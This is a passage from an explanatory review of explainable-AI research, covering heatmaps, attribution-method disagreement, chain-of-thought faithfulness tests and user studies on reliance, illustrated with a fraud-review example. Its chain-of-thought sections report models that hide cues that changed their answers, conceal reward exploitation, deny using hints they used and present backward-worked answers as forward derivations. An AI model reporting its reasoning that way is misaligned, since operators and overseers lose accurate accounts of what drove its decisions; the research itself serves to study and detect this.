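Heatmaps made people less favorable toward the dependent classifier, but their ratings fell only to the middle of the scale. Only the group given both a warning and concept scores rejected it. Concept scores measure how much a named concept, such as stripes, affects a prediction. Someone has to name the concept before the software can test it, so the scores can only confirm an existing suspicion.

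Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 networks to depend on a planted feature and 100 to ignore it, then trained another classifier to tell the two groups apart from their heatmaps. On unseen networks, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, this classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple images and at least 98% on another. It often succeeded even on images without the planted feature, where a person could see nothing unusual. However, it had learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted by whether they depended on the same planted feature. An analyst with one fraud classifier has no such collection, and would need to know the spurious feature to build one.

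Results since 2025 fit this pattern. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise emotions in speech partly from coughs that the researchers had added. The explanations located the coughs well, with an average score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Like the snow in the photographs, the coughs were present in the input being explained. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the researchers planted a small patch in the training images, and the classifier then mislabelled a test image. Grad-CAM could not mark the patch because the test image didn't contain it, so the researchers had to trace the error back to the training images to find its cause.

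Other recent tools do not rely on a person reading displays for individual cases. *UNBOX* (2026) uses only an image classifier's output probabilities to search for the words that best describe whatever makes it choose a label. For the label "space bar", those words can describe someone typing. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers by examining cases where a suspicious cue is present but the correct label is not the one it usually accompanies. For the fraud classifier, these would be legitimate orders sent by express courier. If the classifier flags them more often than legitimate orders sent another way, the tool treats the courier as a possible influence and tests altered copies. This requires many labelled cases, so it suits a developer better than an analyst reviewing one order.

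### Methods that disagree about the same case

LIME and SHAP can explain the same score differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all ignored differences in the size of the numbers, which they knew were on different scales. Most counted it as a disagreement if two methods picked different top factors, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a factor pushed the score up or down.

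The paper turns these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* factors that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same position in both. Suppose LIME's top three factors for the two phones are new device, unfamiliar address and late hour, while SHAP's are unfamiliar address, new device and express courier. Feature agreement is 2/3, but rank agreement is 0. Krishna and colleagues tested six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found that the methods often disagreed.

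They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. One person interviewed earlier had seen a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards refusal under one method and against refusal under another. This person would trust the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. The classifier and its output were the same in both cases, so the person was judging only how plausible the explanation was.

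Two methods can disagree and both be right, because they may measure different quantities. LIME fits a local formula, while SHAP averages over a reference group. Heatmaps can differ for a similar reason, as Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*. A map may show why the classifier chose "husky", or why it chose "husky" over "shih-tzu". Fur texture matters for telling the two breeds apart but not for telling a dog from a cat. A user who doesn't know which kind of explanation a map shows may misread it.

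*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the classifier so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare data scientists some confusion, but agreement does not prove that the explanations are faithful or that the classifier is sound. An operator seldom sees the disagreement, because someone else has chosen one method and displayed only its results.

### Predicting a simulated classifier

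The tests so far mostly examine the display, but forward simulation also tests whether the reader can predict the classifier's output. In an earlier study by Colin and co-authors, people learned from heatmaps and then predicted a classifier's output for new images. Heatmaps that scored better on computed measures of faithfulness did not clearly lead to better predictions, and on some datasets they were associated with worse ones. Kares and co-authors compared three heatmap methods and found that computed scores, people's ratings and people's performance disagreed about which was best. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which uninformative heatmaps made people worse at predicting the classifier's output, which suggests that a bad explanation can be worse than none.

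Such studies have trouble isolating the effect of faithfulness. The methods they compare also differ in how detailed or cluttered their maps look, and people can often guess an image's label without any help. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, designed an experiment to avoid both problems. They showed 200 people wavy lines, each 200 points long. Each line contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), 30 points wide. The rest of the line rose and fell by similar amounts, so the peak or valley was hard to spot.

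A heatmap highlighted the part of the line that had supposedly determined the classifier's answer. There was no actual classifier; the researchers fixed each answer when they generated the line, so they knew the correct explanation exactly. One group saw correctly placed heatmaps. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways until it overlapped the true region by 85%, 70% or 55%. A 70% overlap means a shift of only about nine points. Even the correct heatmap showed only where to look, so participants still had to discover that peaks meant A and valleys meant B. They practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the answers for 20 more without it. Guessing would give an accuracy of .50.

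| Overlap with the true region | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy had little room left to fall from 70% to 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of ten percentage points or more.

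Individual scores differed widely from the average among the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps. Of these, 23 scored at least .8, while many of the others did little better than guess. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above .75, so less accurate heatmaps reduced the number of people who could predict the classifier well. But even with fully correct heatmaps, more than half the people scored below .8, although the rule was simple and they had practised with feedback.

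Of the 23 who did, 12 could name the rule, nine described a different pattern, and two reported none. Some may have picked up the rule without being able to put it into words, so the answers probably understate what they had learned. In the 85% group, 17 people named the rule, but only eight of them scored at least .8. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting, not the shape of the line beneath it.

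### Feeling that one understands

Baer and colleagues also asked participants whether they understood how the classifier worked. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% said they did, compared with 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%. Half of the predictions would have been right by chance, and accuracy above that level fell from 19 points to 2.5, a loss of 87%. The share of people who said they understood fell by 37%, although this was a larger drop in percentage points than the one in accuracy. At 55% overlap, more than a third of the group said they understood the classifier, though the group predicted it barely better than chance.

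The ratings also did not identify who had understood. Among people shown fully correct heatmaps, those who rated the explanations more highly also tended to predict better, with correlations of .28 to .43. In the other groups, most of the correlations were close to zero. If a company surveyed its analysts about a factor display, they might therefore say they understood the classifier, and the company might be unable to tell from their answers whether they did. The survey would be least informative when the display was unfaithful, which is when the company would most need a warning.

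These results come from one kind of heatmap and an abstract task. A fraud analyst might notice that the highlighted factors make no sense, but nobody could make that judgment about a wavy line. Every group had a heatmap, so the experiment doesn't show whether a poor one is worse than none. The percentages measure the overlap between two regions, so they don't transfer to other measures of faithfulness.

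### How people read the bars

The factor displays in fraud and credit use bars more often than heatmaps. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people read bar displays. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a classifier's output, for instance whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. Each case had five attributes, such as alcohol and acidity. Some displays had signed bars, like the red and green factors on the fraud screen, and others showed only how important each attribute was.

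With signed bars, every student eventually added up the bars on each side and chose the larger total. With importance bars, students used a mixture of strategies. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values for the most important attributes, and some worked out a direction for each attribute before adding. Others looked for patterns in bar lengths and ignored the wine's actual attributes, which is a mistake because an attribute's importance depends on its value.

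The researchers turned these strategies into CoAX, a computer model of a person with limited memory who compares each new case with the ones she remembers. They then tested 335 people online. With the explanations on screen, people who had signed bars predicted the classifier's answers significantly better than people who had never seen an explanation, and slightly better than people with importance bars. After the bars were removed, people who had practised with either kind did better than those who had never seen one. CoAX matched people's individual answers more closely than three standard machine learning models, but two of those models did better for signed bars on a measure that penalises extra parameters. Using CoAX, the researchers estimated that between 22% and 35% of the people with importance bars ignored them, depending on the dataset.

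Someone can do well at forward simulation by adding up the bars, without learning much about the classifier. SHAP values and the base value add up to the classifier's output, so a person who sums them already has the answer. She would correctly predict the score of 0.9 from fraud classifiers A and B without being able to tell the two apart. Tests without the bars are therefore more informative about what people have learned. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues removed the signed bars, only 32% to 65% of people still seemed to estimate each attribute's effect and add the results. The rest relied on a few attributes that they thought mattered in general.

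### Predicting a classifier and catching its mistakes

Forward simulation cannot show whether an analyst would notice a classifier's mistakes, because an analyst who can predict every output may still not recognize which ones are wrong. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure reliance on advice or the quality of joint decisions. They defend it as a minimum test, arguing that explanations that don't help people predict a classifier in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. This is reasonable for displays meant to convey how the classifier works, but not for the kind of explanation Fok and Weld want, which can help an operator check the answer without teaching her anything about the classifier.

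The simulated classifier in Baer and colleagues' experiment was also always right, so a heatmap that was correct about the classifier was correct about the task too. Participants never saw a faithful explanation of a wrong decision. The researchers propose an experiment that varies these two kinds of correctness separately, so some participants would see an accurate account of flawed reasoning. It would show whether people recognise the flaw or simply learn to predict it.

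## Tests of whether rationale text reports what drove the output

A heatmap leaves the reader to work out why the marked region mattered. Rationale text gives reasons in ordinary sentences, such as "New device and unfamiliar address" for the score of 560, but the system may have reached that score in some other way. How far the operator can rely on the text depends partly on how it was produced.

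### Four ways to produce a reason

The simplest way to generate rationale text is with a template. After the classifier has produced a score, a program turns the top few features from a method such as SHAP into stock phrases, so the phrases cannot have affected the score. They are at best as faithful as the attributions, and they usually contain less information, since a phrase like "unfamiliar address" doesn't show how large that feature's attribution was.

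Other systems quote an excerpt of the input, such as a line from the customer's message to the shop. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that software typically picks such excerpts after the prediction, using methods such as LIME and SHAP. The customer did write the quoted words, but the classifier may have relied on others. The excerpt also doesn't show how the classifier combined the words. In Sun's fact-checking example, a display might mark the name "Rodney" without showing that what mattered was the match between the name in the claim and the name in the evidence. Some systems instead pass only the excerpt to the classifier. The decision then depends on those words, though the operator still can't see why the system chose them or how it used them.

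A language model can also output a decision first and write a reason afterwards, in which case the reason cannot have influenced the decision. The model writes the reason from the same input plus its own answer, so it may give the true grounds or whatever grounds usually accompany such an answer. If a second model writes the reason, it has no information about the first model's computation unless someone supplies it.

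Finally, the model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Language models generate text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on everything before it. Reasoning written before the decision can therefore affect it, but it doesn't have to. Many recent models write out long reasoning and then a shorter answer for the user. Depending on the product, the operator may see the reasoning, a summary of it, or only the answer.

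Researchers often treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. In 217 of them, the method or safety argument would fail if the reasoning did not reflect the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### Adding a cue and looking for it in the text

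The main test of faithfulness changes the input in a way that changes the answer, then checks whether the text mentions the change. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this version:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in this subject believes the answer is C".
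3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to that option.
4. Count the share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

In the fraud case, suppose a language model recommends approving the order for two phones. A researcher then adds a note that a senior analyst has already marked the order as fraud. The model now recommends declining it, and its rationale lists the new device and unfamiliar address as the reasons. Both facts were in the original input, so they cannot explain the change. An operator who saw only the second recommendation could not know this.

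The test can show that a rationale is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful. Barez and colleagues point out that a rationale mentioning the cue may still omit other influences or include steps that did not affect the output.

### Results from 2026

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. The models received cues about a user's preferences, for instance that she was politically conservative, and then answered a question on which people with different preferences disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Some cues stated the preference in a summary, while others left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails or browsing history. Some came in the user's message and others from a tool,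 a program that fetches information for the model.

The researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to fit the answer to the preference, not just whether it mentioned the preference. In every condition, between 43% and 58% of the answers followed the preference. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool rather than a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven of them. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

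A language model that reviews orders would get much of its information through tools, from customer records and old messages. If a remark in an old support ticket changed the decision, the model's reasoning might well omit it. However, Gema and colleagues used contested opinions rather than evidence about fraud, so their exact rates may not apply to order review.

Young's March 2026 study tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of cue. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the wrong answer that the cue suggested. Young used two methods to measure how often the reasoning in these cases acknowledged the cue. The first was to ask another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The second was to count any reasoning with a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", as acknowledging the cue, and to send the rest to a panel of three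 models.

| Model | Acknowledged the cue, phrases plus panel | Acknowledged the cue, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B has the highest acknowledgement rate of the 12 models by one method but only the seventh highest by the other. For the professor cue, the overall rate was 97.3% with the phrases and panel but 53.9% with Claude Sonnet 4. The two methods differ in how they treat a text that mentions the professor's opinion and then argues for the same answer as if it had reached it independently. Young (2026) concludes in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that faithfulness, as these tests define it, is not an objective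 property of a model that one number can capture. Comparisons within one method are safer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that models acknowledged a supposed leak of the answer key in 79.4% of cases, but a reminder of their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

These rates are for the model's working, which the operator may not see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where the model had given the wrong answer that the cue suggested, and searched the working and the visible answer separately for words related to the cue.

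| Where words connected with the cue appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both the working and the visible answer | 32.4% |
| Only the working | 55.4% |
| Only the visible answer | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

An operator who reads only the visible answer would therefore find a trace of the cue in about a third of these cases. The search counted ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which long working may contain for other reasons, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But these chance matches can hardly explain the gap in a model like GPT-OSS-120B, which had matching words in 93% of its working but in none of its 819 visible answers. Young suggests training may be the cause. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, nothing encourages the model to mention in that answer what influenced it.

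Training can also make models more likely to name the cues that influence their answers. *CRoS* (2026) describes a training method that rewards reasoning for having a causal effect on the answer, and compares it with similar methods. In several worked examples, two models answer correctly without a cue and switch to the same wrong answer with it. One gives a plausible derivation, while the other, trained with the new method, names the cue. The second model is no more accurate in these examples, but an operator reading its text would know to ask whether the cue deserved any weight.

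### Earlier cue tests

Turpin and co-authors introduced the cue test for chains of thought in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they rearranged the answer options in the examples before a question so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models often chose that position for the new question too. Their reasoning never mentioned the pattern and justified whichever option they had picked, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one set of tasks.

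Anthropic's 2025 study, "Reasoning models don't always say what they think", applied the test to models trained to reason at length. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the cues that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Rationales that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long rationale is not evidence of disclosure. When training had made a model exploit cues more often to earn rewards, its reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using a hint.

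The rate at which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges cues varies between studies. Barez and colleagues cite another study with a rate of 59%, and Young's main figure was 74.8%. Young gives three possible reasons why his result differs from Anthropic's: his cues were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and his judge may have used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rates from 2025 and 2026 therefore don't show that models have become more faithful.

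How often a model acknowledges a cue also depends on the kind of cue. Young reports that in a test with 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful cues but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the same happened in fraud review, a language model might adopt a senior analyst's correct verdict and present it as its own conclusion from the evidence. An operator who saw both verdicts would mistake them for independent opinions.

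### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Cue tests change the input, but a test can also change the reasoning text and check whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at various points, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same under all these changes, the model probably did not need the text to reach it.

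In one question, 30% of people own at least one television and 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to find the share of all people who own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. The written steps clearly affected the model's answer, because when the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

The effect of the written reasoning varied widely between tasks. On algebra problems, it changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, and accuracy rose from 28% to 43%. On school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, and the model could already answer most of them without it. On seven of the eight tasks, the largest model's answers depended less on the written reasoning than a smaller model's did, apparently because the largest model could do more without writing anything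 down.

A model may also detect the alteration. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the example of a model adding three apples to five. A researcher changes the three to a seven in the model's reasoning, so that the total becomes 12 instead of 8. The model may continue with 12, correct the seven, or continue with 8 without correcting the seven. In the last case, the written step evidently did not produce the total. Barez and colleagues add that a model may never write anything like the altered text on its own, so its reaction may not show how it uses its normal reasoning.

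Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to find out how the model reached its answer, so they could rule out some kinds of unfaithfulness but could not confirm that any text was faithful.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares a model's account of a calculation with evidence from inside the model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it used two parallel paths. One estimated the total, and the other worked out that the last digit was 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had got this answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1.

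The model wrote its explanation of the sum after it had given the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The explanation was plausible because a person would have explained the sum the same way.

Reasoning written before the answer can also mislead. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal signs of the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. When they supplied a wrong answer as a hint, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find intermediate values that would lead to it, then presented them as steps in an ordinary forward derivation.

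*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains how the researchers traced these paths. They built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million features, many of which correspond to concepts a person can recognise. For a given input, they mapped how the features influenced each other and the output. The map was only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by intervening in that model. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the map showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

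Access to a model's internals can reveal errors that no reader of the text could find. The account of carrying the 1, for example, is consistent and leads to the right answer, so only evidence from inside the model shows that it is false. An operator could find other errors without this access. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value of 13 without comment, a contradiction that a careful operator could spot in the text. An operator who suspected that a cue had influenced the output could check by running the model again without it.

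These methods fall well short of full interpretability. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and say that even these successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model has gaps, which they mark as errors, and it doesn't explain how the original moves information between parts of the text, so a calculation missing from the map may still have happened. At the time, understanding the map for an input of a few dozen words took a person several hours. An analyst with a queue of orders could not use it, and a simplified version would be another partial explanation that someone had to check.

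Some methods take less work but give less detail. A probe is a small model trained to predict something from another model's internal activity. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work in which probes were at least as good as a language model that read the full reasoning at predicting whether a model would use a cue. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate a model's internal states into words as it writes each piece of its reasoning, and train a classifier to recognise unfaithful reasoning from those words. Either method could support a warning next to the rationale text, but the warning would also come from a classifier, and the operator would have to judge when to believe it.

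### Whether an omission makes the text unfaithful

Even adding 36 and 59 involved two parallel paths, while a written account can only take one step at a time, so any account must leave something out. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests mistake this incompleteness for unfaithfulness. They found that many of the texts that failed a cue test were faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models. Models also mentioned the cue much more often when given more computation for producing the reasoning, so some omissions may result from limited computation rather than a fixed inability to report the cue.

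Barez and colleagues accept that cue tests can exaggerate the problem. They want a rationale to include every factor that was critical to the answer, but not every internal step. This is a reasonable standard for an operator. A recommendation to decline the phones may truthfully cite the unfamiliar address and omit a hundred minor influences without misleading her. But a cue test counts only cases where the answer changed when the cue appeared. If the senior analyst's note turned an approval into a refusal, the operator needs to know about it, whether researchers call a rationale that omits it unfaithful or merely incomplete.

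### When the model needs its written reasoning

A stronger defence of written reasoning is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without it. A person multiplying two large numbers on paper needs the intermediate results, and anyone who reads the paper can see them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. Lanham and colleagues similarly found that the more numbers a model had to add, the more often its answer changed when it could write out the steps. But on easy tasks, a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work that calls such reasoning "performative".

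Fraud review could involve both kinds of task. If the model has to match 40 refunds against purchases on three accounts to check for missing money, it probably needs to write down the running totals. If it only has to judge whether a new device and an unfamiliar address look suspicious, it probably doesn't need to write anything, so the reasons it gives are less constrained by how it decided. Many classification tasks resemble the second example. The defence is therefore weakest for the brief judgements that operators often review.

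Even when a model needs to write text before answering, the words may not mean what they appear to mean. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems when they could produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. Other researchers found that models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning. In these cases, the benefit seems to come partly from the extra computation rather than the content of the steps. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from filler in their 2023 model, so the effect depends on the model and its training.

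### Checking the reasons without trusting the report

Rationale text might still help an operator who gives up on learning how the model reached its answer. The model's account of 36 + 59 misdescribed its computation but was still a valid proof that the answer is 95. The account meets Fok and Weld's standard because anyone can confirm the result by following the steps.

Barez and colleagues discuss a medical version of the argument, in which a model might reach a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then justify it with textbook knowledge. A doctor can compare that justification with the patient's symptoms, and may find it more useful than an accurate report of the copying. Barez and colleagues object that she may come to trust the system too much, and that the textbook justification could hide a systematic error in how the model matches cases.

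Checking the stated reasons works better when those reasons, if true, establish the conclusion. The steps of the addition do, because anyone who accepts them all must accept the answer. "New device and unfamiliar address" can be true of a transaction that isn't fraudulent. If the model recommended declining because of a mistaken note from the senior analyst, checking those two facts could make the operator more confident in a bad decision, unless she also looked for evidence that the model had not mentioned.

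## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch wrong recommendations

Someone who can predict a classifier's output from its explanations may still accept its mistakes. Researchers test whether explanations help people notice wrong recommendations by asking them to decide cases with known answers, with and without an explanation. Most participants are members of the public, recruited online, who judge hotel reviews, used-car prices, trivia questions and the like. Experiments with clinicians and fraud analysts are rarer.

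### The three-group design

The standard experiment assigns people at random to three groups, which work on the same cases:

1. The first group gets no aid.
2. The second sees the classifier's recommendation.
3. The third sees the recommendation and an explanation.

Comparing people who have no aid with people who see only a recommendation measures the recommendation's effect, and comparing that second group with people who also see an explanation measures the explanation's effect. A researcher who compared only people with no aid and people with an explained recommendation would attribute the recommendation's effect to the explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment with the three-group design, in which people chose between two answers in a task based on real-world data. Seeing the prediction tended to help them, but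 adding the explanation brought no specific further benefit.

Many experiments have no group that works without the classifier. They can still measure the effect of adding an explanation, but not whether people do better with the classifier's help than without it.

Accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors, so researchers also need to report results separately for right and wrong recommendations. When there are only two possible answers, a person can decide correctly by accepting a right recommendation or by overriding a wrong one. Suppose a share *p* of the recommendations are right, and an explanation raises acceptance of right ones by *a* percentage points and of wrong ones by *b*. Then

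change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b.

A display that makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong, can change their accuracy without making them better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If the classifier is right 75% of the time, their accuracy rises by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points. If it is right half the time, their accuracy stays the same, and if it is right 40% of the time, their accuracy falls by 2 points.

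In some experiments, participants also answer before they see the recommendation. Researchers then usually count overreliance only when a participant switches from their own answer to a wrong recommendation. In other experiments, researchers count every wrong recommendation that participants accept, including those that match a mistake they would have made anyway, so overreliance rates from the two designs are not comparable.

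### More agreement with right and wrong advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations could help a person and a classifier together do better than either alone. They pointed out that explanations had improved decisions only in studies where the AI alone outperformed both the people and the best team of person and AI. People in such studies can improve simply by agreeing with the AI more often, so Bansal and colleagues chose three tasks on which the classifier was about as accurate as the participants.

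In two of the tasks, people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative. Some people saw highlighted words that supported the classifier's preferred label, and others saw highlights for both labels. A third version switched between these two displays, and a fourth used explanations from experts. The comparison group saw the classifier's confidence but no explanation.

People working with the classifier did better than people or the classifier alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

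Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern with written explanations from a recent language model, GPT-5.1. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings, for which three car experts had independently determined the right answers. The model received the photographs and technical details and gave advice on each listing. The researchers chose listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time.

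All participants received advice, and half also saw a short written explanation. Half of those who saw the explanation, and half of those who didn't, saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, which made four groups in total.

| Shown to participants | Accepted right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
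| Overall advice and separate assessments | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice and explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| Overall advice, separate assessments and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions, which Mishra and colleagues call "appropriate reliance", by 2.1 points for people who saw only the overall advice and by 3.8 points for people who also saw the separate assessments. The gain came from people accepting correct advice more often. Across both comparisons, they accepted it 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. This small drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that explanations helped people catch errors.

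The formula above gives almost the same overall gain, since 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 is about 3 points. All of it comes from greater acceptance of right advice. Someone who accepted every piece of advice without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, which is better than any of the four groups. Participants overrode right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. A company that measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations worked, but they would not help reviewers catch the model's errors.

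Showing the separate assessments was more clearly harmful. People who saw them overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for people who did not. The display changed behaviour only when the photographs and the technical details supported the same answer, which made people more willing to accept the advice. Participants treated this agreement as evidence that the advice was right, but by design the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

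Those explanations were sentences, but a fraud analyst more often sees a list of factors. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested SHAP displays on 200 people, who judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The classifier was 98% accurate, so the researchers tampered with some of its input to make it wrong half the time. They counted how often people switched from a correct answer to a wrong recommendation, and from a wrong answer to a correct one.

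People who felt they could see how the system reached its recommendations switched to them more often, and the estimated effects for right and wrong recommendations were almost identical (0.174 and 0.173). These people also trusted the system's competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong recommendations.

However, these estimates link people's behaviour to what they said about the system, so they do not show that the SHAP display caused the switches. Seeing the display was itself much more weakly related to switching, with correlations of .105 for switches to wrong recommendations and .039 for switches to right ones. With 200 people, neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

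### When checking becomes cheap

People might accept wrong recommendations because they cannot use explanations to detect errors, or because they think checking is not worth the effort. Vasconcelos and co-authors (2023) argued that effort matters, and tested this in five maze experiments with a total of 731 people. A simulated AI told participants which exit a maze led to, and some participants also saw an explanation of the route.

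Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where checking a route took much less work than finding one. They made little difference in easy mazes because people had little trouble finding the way themselves. Overreliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money people could earn by answering correctly.

This result supports Fok and Weld's view, but a route through a maze is unusually easy to check. In less clear-cut tasks, whether explanations help depends on whether they give people something they can check.

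In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of adding either a written explanation or links to sources to a language model's answer. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with answers from an invented chatbot named Theta that was right half the time. The explanation gave arguments for the answer and did not necessarily describe how the model had reached it.

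| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of an earlier group got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. When people saw only the chatbot's answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both. When the chatbot was wrong, explanations also raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale.

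Sources increased agreement with correct answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. They reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points when shown alone, but by only 1.3 points when shown with an explanation. Adding links to a persuasive text might therefore help little.

The sources were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the chatbot was wrong, participants gave the right final answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24.2% if they had sources but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may reflect how careful they were.

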